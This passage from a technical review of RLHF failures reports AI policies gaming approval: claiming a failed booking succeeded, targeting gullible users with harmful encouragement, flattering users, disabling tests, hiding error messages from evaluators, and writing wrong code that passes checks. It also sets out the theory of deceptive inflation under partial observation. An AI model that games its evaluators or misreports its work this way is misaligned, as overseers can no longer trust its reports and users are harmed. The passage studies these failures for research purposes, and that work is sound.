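### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues ran the first detailed experiment on this problem with language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and had other language models play its users. In each round the policy held conversations, the simulated users' reactions marked some of them as especially good or bad, and an algorithm made the policy more like the good ones. The conversations began from about 128,000 different situations of four kinds:

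- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for behaviour such as drug use, violence or theft. The policy learned to encourage them.
- In booking tasks where the tool failed, the policy learned to claim success, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as though nothing had happened.
- In advice conversations, undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks.
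- In political conversations, the policy learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

The original model behaved acceptably almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every therapy user would reward such encouragement. So they divided these users into a susceptible group, whose descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and an independent group that rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat the others properly. It could tell the groups apart from other differences between the descriptions, even without an explicit hint of gullibility.

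Such targeting is hard to catch by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible and an auditor reads 100 random conversations, the sample has a 13% chance of containing no susceptible users. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding standard safety training data did little to reduce it, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. The added data did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the policy looked safer but still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

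The other attempt used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before the policy could learn from them. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used vetoed conversations as bad examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, vetoes stopped the policy from lying about success, but it learned to discourage the trip instead, which is harder to recognise as deception. In the therapy and political conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected most of the harm, but the policy still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that GPT-4o-mini had passed.

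### How a taste for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with false beliefs. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and the response either endorses or corrects it. As in the earlier calculation, the policy that maximizes the standard objective weights each response's original probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the reward model's score and τ is the strength of the penalty.

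Let p be the share of agreeing responses before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/τ) over agreeing responses, m₀ the average over correcting ones, and Z the average over both together. Training then changes the share of agreeing responses by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. For example, suppose 20% of responses agree at first, the reward model gives every agreeing response 1.1 and every correcting one 1.0, and τ = 0.1. Then m₁ is e times m₀, and the share of agreeing responses rises from 20% to 40%. With τ = 0.05, it rises to 65%. Because of the factor p(1 − p), the share changes little if the model already corrects the error almost every time.

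Training can increase the share of agreeing responses even when corrections have a higher average reward. Suppose corrections all score 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0.8 and the other 10% score 1.4, an average of 0.86. With τ = 1, training lowers the share of agreement from 20% to 18%. With a weaker penalty, τ = 0.1, it raises the share to 58%, because the scores of 1.4 dominate m₁.

The average gap in reward is learned from raters' comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response. If the standard choice model is right, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring it are positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. For example, if raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are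 about −0.1, and the reward model gives correction the higher reward on average.

Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and used them to test public reward models. For each prompt, they scored 64 responses written to agree with the belief and 64 written to correct it. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common as the number of candidates grew. On the rest, which were the majority, it made correction more common.

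The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It also assumes that raters' preferences are fixed, so it describes how an agent can exploit those preferences but not how it can create new ones.

A study at Meta suggests that people's preference for agreeable responses is weaker than many accounts of sycophancy imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the responses were in three sets of human comparisons. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which uses crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Many of the larger differences occurred where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

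The pattern changes when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Chatbot Arena's voters then favoured agreement by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistaken claim in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

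Optimisation can amplify even a weak preference. If agreeing responses won 55% of all comparisons with correcting ones, the reward gap would be about 0.2, and training with τ = 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreement by about 7.

### Users who do not say what they want

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the policy could identify susceptible users from their descriptions. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the policy cannot identify them. Zhang and colleagues used RLVER, an existing method for training empathetic chatbots in which the reward is a simulated user's emotional state at the end of a conversation. In RLVER's standard set of users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 0% to 50% while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

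They then gave the trained policies 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged half of the posters at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. This rate stayed almost unchanged after training without validation-seekers, but rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to the share of validation-seekers.

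Zhang and colleagues found that training lowered the threshold at which the policies sided with a poster. It did not reduce their discrimination, meaning how differently they treated posters who were at fault and those who were not. The original model sided with 61% of the posters who were not at fault. In the usual statistical model, a policy with the same discrimination but a lower threshold might side with 76% of those posters and 50% of the at-fault ones.

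Asking for honesty hardly helped. Across runs with at least the standard share of validation-seekers, support for at-fault posters rose by 13 points when they made no request and by 11 points when they asked the policy to tell them if they were wrong. The effect also persisted when another model, which did not know the users' goals, rated the conversations instead.

When the policy could see each user's goal during training, it mostly targeted particular users, as in the earlier experiments. It sided with at least 96% of the posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. So the harm falls mainly on the people who reward the behavior if the policy can see their traits, but spreads to people who asked for the opposite if it can't.

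Deployed assistants increasingly have such information. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The experiment involved no further training, so it shows only that models already respond to the cues needed for targeting.

Zhang and colleagues also tested empathetic chatbots that others had released. Five of the six usable ones sided more often than their base models with at-fault posters who asked for honesty. However, the researchers had predicted the effect for two particular models, and only one clearly showed it. The chatbots also differ from their base models in more than the mix of users.

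### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear to the company. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

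The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including newer data and adjustments to memory, had each looked useful but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable responses.

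The checks before release did not stop it. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users given the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. A trial based on users' approval was a poor check on this change, because the same taste for agreement could raise both the training reward and the trial results.

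The episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer at scale. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the thumbs signal removed, and the update also aimed to improve the model's personality. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, show that a change of personality can be enough. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate warmer versions of existing answers, without any user ratings. When a question included a user's false belief, the warm models made about 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. Two models trained on colder versions of the same answers did about as well as their originals, or better.

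OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where users tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But in the two-week example, taking a longer view makes changing the user more rewarding. Neither post reports whether users' standards had changed. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when trial results look good. Those measures do not depend on users' approval.

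### Where informing ends and manipulation begins

Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how a person's standards develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. Influence in this sense isn't necessarily bad, since good teachers and therapists exert it, and so would a chatbot that did their work well.

Requiring the policy's statements to be true would rule out the false claim about the booking, but not the policy's other behaviour. A policy that asks whether the user really wants to visit New York in this weather may be right about the forecast. A policy could also describe only the pleasures of smoking without saying anything false. The first omits the failed booking and the second omits the danger, either of which would have changed the user's decision or rating.

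One could also ask people whether they approve of an influence on them, but their answer depends on when they are asked. People often resent good advice at first, and people who have been manipulated may be grateful. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a fuller model would let people express preferences about changes to their own preferences. Someone might say in advance that they want to be argued out of their mistakes but not worn down by repetition. This would help when people can foresee the kind of influence they will face. Philosophers still disagree about which changes of values are legitimate.

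For training, it may be enough to ask a narrower question: would the method that won approval have worked equally well for a bad response? An explanation that lets an evaluator check each step of a proof should fail to win approval if the proof is invalid. Flattery and appeals to the evaluator's loneliness work for valid and invalid proofs alike, so the approval they win is weak evidence of quality. By this criterion, persuasion becomes corruption when it makes ratings less sensitive to what the designers care about. The criterion can miss deeper harms, such as a gradual change in what someone values, because there the dispute is about what the designers should care about.

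### How much simulated users can prove

A sceptic could say that these experiments built in the behaviour they later found. Williams and colleagues instructed language models to reward certain behaviour, and the policy learned to produce it. They acknowledge that their advice setting is unrealistic, because harmful choices in it led to good experiences that raised later ratings. Zhang and colleagues' result likewise depends on a simulator that rewards validation. Real people can look up a booking, ask a friend or stop using the product, but a simulated user who rates after one or two messages does none of this.

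The objection is sound for claims about people. Nobody can use these experiments to estimate how many users reward flattery, or how easily a chatbot changes their values. But some of the findings are about training, and the simulators did not determine those. A model with safety training found manipulative behaviour by random sampling, and 2% of users were enough for it to learn to target them. Validation-seekers also lowered the threshold for people who asked for honesty. These results should carry over wherever some real users give similar feedback, although how strongly is unknown.

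Data from real users suggest that some do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude. It found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting their beliefs or value judgements, received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations overall. This correlation covers only conversations that users chose to rate, and it doesn't show that the disempowering part earned the approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on real users' "love" reactions. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of such reactions after release, so developers can optimise this kind of approval quite precisely. According to the paper, the model would mainly reward a positive tone if used alone.

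Williams and colleagues argue that an experiment with real users would be expensive and, in settings such as drug use, possibly unethical. They point instead to a study in which RLHF taught models to mislead paid evaluators who had little time to check the answers. Paid evaluators should be harder than real users to manipulate individually, because a policy usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

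The evidence is strongest for catering to tastes people already have, where data from real users and the GPT-4o episode agree with the simulations. It is weakest for lasting changes in what people want. To establish such changes, researchers would have to measure people's standards before and after months of using a policy trained on their approval, and compare the results with those for people who used a different policy.

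## Deceptive inflation and overjustification when evaluators see only part

If evaluators see only part of what a policy did, it can win undeserved approval without changing their standards. A coding assistant may run hundreds of commands, while the user who rates it reads only a summary or a log. The user has to guess the rest, so training rewards whatever makes that guess favourable.

Lang and colleagues analyzed in theory how RLHF is affected when evaluators see only part of what a policy does. The policy may learn to hide its failures so that evaluators overrate it. It may also learn to display its successes even when doing so makes its overall performance worse.

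### What training learns from a partial view

Let h be a trajectory and G(h) its true return. The evaluator sees only an observation O(h), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about what happened. B(h′ | O(h)) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to trajectory h′ after seeing the log. The apparent return is the average over these possibilities:

G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | O(h)) · G(h′), summed over all trajectories h′.

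Suppose a log contains no message about a program. The evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install it (a return of 1) and that the installation failed without being logged (a return of −5). The apparent return G_obs is then −2 whatever happened, because it depends on the trajectory only through the log.

Lang and colleagues keep the standard choice model but assume that evaluators compare apparent returns. An evaluator prefers trajectory h to trajectory k with probability σ(β(G_obs(h) − G_obs(k))). Standard RLHF takes for granted that evaluators see everything, so it treats the same choices as comparisons of true returns. When it works backwards from the choices, it recovers G_obs, up to the usual constant, and mistakes it for the true return. Reinforcement learning then maximises

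J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs(h) over the trajectories that π produces,

although the designers want to maximise the true value J(π).

This derivation requires unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, so the same trajectory always leaves the same log, though different trajectories may leave identical logs. If logs varied at random, the observed choice rates would be averages of several values of σ, and working backwards from them would no longer give G_obs exactly. Direct preference optimization has the same problem, because it learns from the same comparisons.

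*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) attributes the failure to training the reward model on whole trajectories when the evaluator saw only part of them. The model then links the evaluator's verdicts to events the evaluator never saw.

Lang and colleagues prove that a partial view does no harm, in the sense that J_obs equals J, when the evaluator knows exactly how the policy and the environment behave and updates beliefs perfectly. Such an evaluator could judge the policy correctly without looking at any logs. Real evaluators don't have this knowledge, and the policy keeps changing during training.

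### Two definitions and a theorem

The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(h) = max(0, G_obs(h) − G(h))

E⁻(h) = max(0, G(h) − G_obs(h))

E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the trajectories of policy π. Lang and colleagues then compare π with a reference policy π_ref, for which they use the best policy by the true reward:

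- π exhibits deceptive inflation if E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
- π exhibits overjustification if E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

Deceptive inflation and overjustification are both defined by comparison with a reference policy, without regard to intent. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to evaluators than the reference and they overestimate its performance more. It shows overjustification if evaluators underestimate its performance less, but it performs worse than the reference.

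Overjustification leaves people better informed, but it can take time away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan.

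Their theorem covers the case where training picks the wrong policy. Let π_obs be a policy that maximises J_obs but not J, and let π\* be one that maximises J but not J_obs. If observations are deterministic, π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π\*.

The proof is short. For every trajectory, G_obs(h) − G(h) = E⁺(h) − E⁻(h), because at least one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

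J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Now write this equation for both policies, subtract one from the other and rearrange:

[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π\*)] + [E⁻(π\*) − E⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π\*)] + [J(π\*) − J(π_obs)]

Both brackets on the right are positive because π_obs looks better than π\* but is worse, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive. If overestimation is higher under π_obs, the policy exhibits deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If underestimation is lower, it exhibits overjustification, because it is also worse.

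The conditions exclude ties because the definition of deceptive inflation requires π_obs to look better than the other policy. If the two looked equally good, evaluators might still overestimate π_obs more, but the definition would not apply.

The subtraction doesn't depend on how the evaluator forms beliefs or on either policy being optimal. The result therefore holds for any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse, including two versions from the same training run. However, it only classifies failures that have already occurred, and doesn't predict how often training fails or how severe the failures are.

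A version with quantities says more about the cost. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, apply the idea to language-model agents that evaluators judge mainly by the final outcome. Their evaluator needs no explicit beliefs and can be any function that scores what is visible. Let Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) be the net error in a policy's favour. Then

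J(π\*) − J(π_obs) ≤ Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π\*).

When developers choose the policy that looks best to evaluators, the true loss can't exceed the extra error in that policy's favor compared with the best policy. If developers could show that evaluators' net error never differed between policies by more than 0.5, they would lose at most 0.5 by choosing this way. A large error that was the same for all policies would cause no loss.

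### Hidden error messages

In the first of Lang and colleagues' two main examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, which are worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, software for running computations on graphics cards. Installing CUDA successfully is worth another 10, while a failure that appears in the log is worth −5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A hidden failure is worth −5 − r, where r ≥ 0 is how much the evaluator dislikes the concealment. A successful installation produces a message with or without this instruction.

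If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure. Let p_H be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure. With r = 1, the possible behaviours have these values:

| Chance that CUDA installs | Behaviour after the drivers | True value J | J_obs if p_H = 0.5 | J_obs if p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
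| 50% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA installs half the time, the best behaviour is to try it and log any errors. An evaluator with p_H = 0.5 teaches the policy to hide errors instead, because hiding them appears to be worth 4.5, compared with 3.5 for logging them. Hiding errors is deceptive inflation because it has an average overestimation error of 1.5, while honest logging has zero.

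The switch between the two behaviours depends on what happens after a failure, since they are otherwise the same. A logged failure costs 5 in the evaluator's eyes. A missing message costs p_H(5 + r), the probability of a hidden failure times its cost. Hiding errors therefore looks better whenever

p_H < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the evaluator has to be more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure before honest logging looks better than hiding. With r = 5, more than 50% is enough. With r = 0, hiding looks better at any p_H below 1, but it does no harm because the evaluator doesn't mind it.

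### When suspicion backfires

More suspicion solves the problem when CUDA installs half the time, but not when it installs only 10% of the time. Attempting the installation is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in three, so at 10% the agent should stop after the drivers. An evaluator with p_H = 0.5 again teaches the policy to hide errors. With p_H = 0.9, the policy logs its errors but still makes the attempt, which is worth −2.5, when stopping would be worth 1.

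The suspicious evaluator causes overjustification instead of deceptive inflation. An agent that stops leaves the same log as one that hid a failure, so the evaluator suspects both equally and values stopping at −4.4, when its true value is 1. The agent looks better to the evaluator if it tries an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. The policy's true value still improves slightly, from −3.4 to −2.5.

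The policy does not learn to stop at any value of p_H. Hiding errors always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success earns visible credit. A missing message indicates a hidden failure if the policy always hides its failures, but not if it always stops. An evaluator who knew the policy could tell these cases apart, but one with a fixed level of suspicion has to treat them alike.

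### Needless verbose logs

In the other example, an agent has installed the programming language Python and may also install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy is worth 5 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. By default the log reports only errors, so a log without errors could mean either that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried it. The agent can choose verbose logging, which confirms a success but reduces its value to 5 − r, because the evaluator would rather not see the long log this produces.

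Let p_D be the evaluator's trust, meaning the probability that silence indicates a successful installation. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, the values, counted from the point where Python is installed, are:

| Behaviour after Python | True value | Apparent value if p_D = 0.9 | Apparent value if p_D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install, default log | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
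| Install, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The policy learns to do nothing and still get credit when the evaluator is trusting, and to use verbose logs when the evaluator is distrustful. The second behavior is overjustification, because the policy loses 0.5 of true value by providing proof the evaluator didn't want.

Let p be the chance that the installation succeeds. Stopping appears to be worth 5p_D. Verbose installation is worth p(5 − r) − (1 − p), or p(6 − r) − 1, and looks exactly that good because its log is unambiguous. The policy therefore switches from verbose logging to stopping when p_D rises above

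(p(6 − r) − 1)/5,

which is 0.3 in this case. Default installation, the best choice, never wins. Stopping produces the same silence as a successful default installation without the risk of a visible error.

With the trusting evaluator, the policy that stops meets the definition of deceptive inflation, as expected, but oddly also that of overjustification. It meets the second definition because evaluators underestimate default installation by 0.25 on average but never underestimate stopping, and stopping is the worse policy. A policy can therefore formally exhibit overjustification without displaying anything.

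Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by simulation. They calculated an artificial evaluator's choices for 28 pairs of trajectories, fitted a reward model to those choices and computed its best policy. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the policy differed from the prediction in four settings, each time using verbose logs when the formula predicted that it would stop. This may be because the reward model gave each state a fixed reward. Such rewards can reproduce G_obs exactly in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy example. The simulations test the algebra but not whether people follow the assumed model of evaluators, because the artificial evaluator was built to follow it.

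### Overestimated policies can still be the best ones

Other examples in Lang and colleagues' appendix show why developers can't find bad policies by looking for overestimated ones.

Suppose four actions lead to outcomes worth 10, 8, 2 and 0, except that the first leads to the outcome worth 0 half the time, so it averages 5. The evaluator can't tell 10 from 8 or 2 from 0, and considers the outcomes in each pair equally likely. Training selects the second action, which is the best choice even though the evaluator overestimates its value as 9.

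Now suppose the outcomes are worth 10, −20, 4 and 2. The evaluator can't tell 10 from −20, so both appear to be worth −5, and can't tell 4 from 2, so both appear to be worth 3. If the action worth 2 occasionally ends in the outcome worth −20, training selects the action worth 4. The evaluator underestimates that action, but the agent still misses the action worth 10 because it appears to be worth −5.

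Both cases depend on a comparison with the best available policy, which developers usually don't know. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding why training went wrong than for detecting that it did.

### What the model assumes about evaluators

Lang and colleagues describe their evaluator as an optimistic simplification. Real people don't calculate expected returns over every possible trajectory, and in a complex environment they form beliefs only about a few features that matter to them. These limits seem unlikely to make the problem smaller.

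Evaluators cannot always avoid the problem by choosing differently. Suppose an agent can aim for outcome a, b or c. Outcome c is the best, but b looks identical to it, and attempts at c occasionally end in a. Training selects b if evaluators prefer the appearance shared by b and c, because b produces that appearance every time, and it selects a if they prefer the appearance of a. No strict preference between the two appearances therefore leads to c.

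The evaluator in the model is also stateless, so the same log always gets the same judgement. This excludes policies that change what people want, as well as evaluators who learn. An evaluator who discovered the trick with the error messages would become more suspicious, which would help in the CUDA example when success is likely but cause overjustification when it is not.

In the model, observations depend only on the environment's state, not directly on the agent's actions. The model therefore doesn't cover an agent that reports on its own work, such as one that manages someone's savings and reports growth that didn't happen. A modeller could include such reports in the state, but would then have to specify how far the evaluator believes them.

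*RLHS* (2025) points to another omission in Lang and colleagues' setting, where everything that matters to the user happens during the interaction. A user may see all of a recommendation and still rate it too highly because the harm comes later, for example after a purchase. *RLHS* treats this misprediction as a separate problem. One could extend the trajectory to include the later consequences and count them as unobserved, and the subtraction in the proof would still work. But the evaluator's belief would then be a forecast, and showing the evaluator more of what the agent did might not improve it.

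### An experiment with evaluators short of time

People may also miss things in front of them because they have no time to look. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people with too little time to check. The experiments used two tasks with known correct answers and models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

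In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the text but had three minutes per question. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether each was correct. They could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

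These evaluators judged the models before and after training but didn't supply the training reward. For the questions, one reward model was trained on earlier evaluations of similar arguments and another on general Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest available tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts.

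Approval rose in all three settings while correctness hardly changed. The false positive rates below cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
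| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

If an approved response scores 1 and a rejected one 0, then by the identity from the proof, approval minus correctness equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The evaluators' error rate is the sum of these two averages. For the programs, if correctness didn't change, the share of responses that were wrong but approved rose by about 14 points while the share that were right but rejected stayed the same, which is deceptive inflation relative to the model before training.

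Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't simply less careful. But the trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on tests, and the programs could pass every test they wrote. In the question task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models improved at the tasks and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often.

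### A failed replication

Wen and colleagues presented their results as a consequence of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute this after examining the code. In the question task, the software cut the texts so short that the policy lacked the information to find the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models were not given the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

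They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and made smaller changes such as prompting the policy to reason before answering. This time, accuracy and reward both rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%.

In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but left out the missing text again. Accuracy was barely above chance, so the text clearly mattered. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. Chandna and colleagues attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information, but this run suggests that the older model or the prompts also contributed.

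The replication covers one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. They only inspected the programming task, where the software had shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The original paper doesn't mention these restrictions, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers replied that the limited information was part of the design, because evaluators in realistic conditions can't check everything either.

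Even so, the evaluators in the original study did approve more wrong answers after training. The study shows that a policy trained against a poorly informed judge can learn arguments that also mislead people with access to the evidence. It doesn't show how often this happens when developers give the policy and the reward model the information they need.

A reward model that never sees the text is an extreme case of partial observability. It can reward an argument for sounding right but cannot check it against the text. Lang and colleagues' theory would predict the difference between 72% and near-chance accuracy, but this result is weak evidence for the theory because the policy also lost access to the text. A cleaner experiment would always give the policy the full text and vary only how much of it the evaluator sees. The booking tasks that Williams and colleagues used come closer, because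 only the policy could see that the tool had failed.

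## What can be inferred when the evaluator's blind spots are known

Standard RLHF treats evaluators as if they saw everything, so it rewards a policy for what they believe it did. Developers could instead model what evaluators see and believe, and use that model to infer their values from their choices. This fixes some of the failures in the installation examples. But Lang and colleagues prove that with some blind spots, no amount of feedback can fully determine what evaluators value, even if the learning system knows their beliefs exactly.

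### Two outcomes that look the same

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a faulty program. It can fix the fault, disable the test that exposes it, or report failure. Fixing the fault and disabling the test leave the same log, in which every test passes. An evaluator who sees this log thinks there is an 80% chance of a real fix and a 20% chance of a disabled test. To this evaluator, a real fix is worth 10, a disabled test −20 and a reported failure 0. The log therefore appears to be worth

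0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

With β = 1, the evaluator prefers this log to a reported failure σ(4), or about 98%, of the time. A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can work back from that frequency to the number 4, but no further. If F is the value of a fix and D the value of a disabled test, the feedback reveals only that

0.8F + 0.2D = 4.

The true values, F = 10 and D = −20, satisfy this equation, but so do F = 0 and D = 20. The agent should fix the fault if the first pair is correct and disable the test if the second is. Both pairs predict the same choices by the evaluator, so no number of further comparisons would help the learner decide between them.

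### What feedback leaves open

Lang and colleagues' theorem describes this gap for any number of trajectories and observations. Let G be the list of true returns, one for each trajectory. Let B be the table of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying B by G averages the true returns, weighted by the beliefs in each row, and gives the list of apparent returns, one for each observation.

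As with standard RLHF, unlimited comparisons determine the apparent returns up to a constant. However, changes to G don't affect the apparent returns if they average to zero in every row of B. In the example, lowering F by 10 and raising D by 40 has no effect because 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 40 = 0. The set of all such changes is called the kernel of B, written ker B.

The learner has one more clue. A return is a sum of rewards for individual states, so some lists of returns are impossible. Let Γ be the operation that turns rewards into returns. The possible lists then form its image, im Γ. The theorem states that a return function G̃ fits all the feedback exactly when

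G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ belongs to both ker B and im Γ

and c is a constant. The overlap of ker B and im Γ is the return ambiguity. If it contains only zero, feedback determines the returns up to a constant, and the learner can find the best policy.

Even under full observation, different reward functions can produce the same returns up to a constant, but only ambiguity in the returns beyond that constant can change which policy is best.

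### When the gap closes

In the NumPy example, the log is the same whether the agent installs NumPy quietly or never tries. The learner cannot separate the values of these two runs from B alone, but it can by using other runs. The agent may also try to install NumPy before Python, which visibly fails. Comparing that run with an empty one shows that a failure lowers the value by 1. Adding 1 to the value of a run in which Python installs and NumPy visibly fails then gives the value of installing Python and stopping.

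The only reward still unknown is the one for a quiet success. If the evaluator's trust is 0.9 and silence appears to add 4.5 to the value of Python, a quiet success must have a reward of 4.5/0.9 = 5. The calculation works because a failure has the same reward wherever it occurs, which is the kind of restriction that im Γ expresses.

In the CUDA example, the learner cannot resolve the ambiguity this way. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and no other run distinguishes the two cases. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, valuing a successful installation at 20 with suppression and 0 without it fits the feedback as well as the true value of 10 for both. A learner that infers the first pair of values will train the policy to hide errors, even though it has modelled the evaluator correctly.

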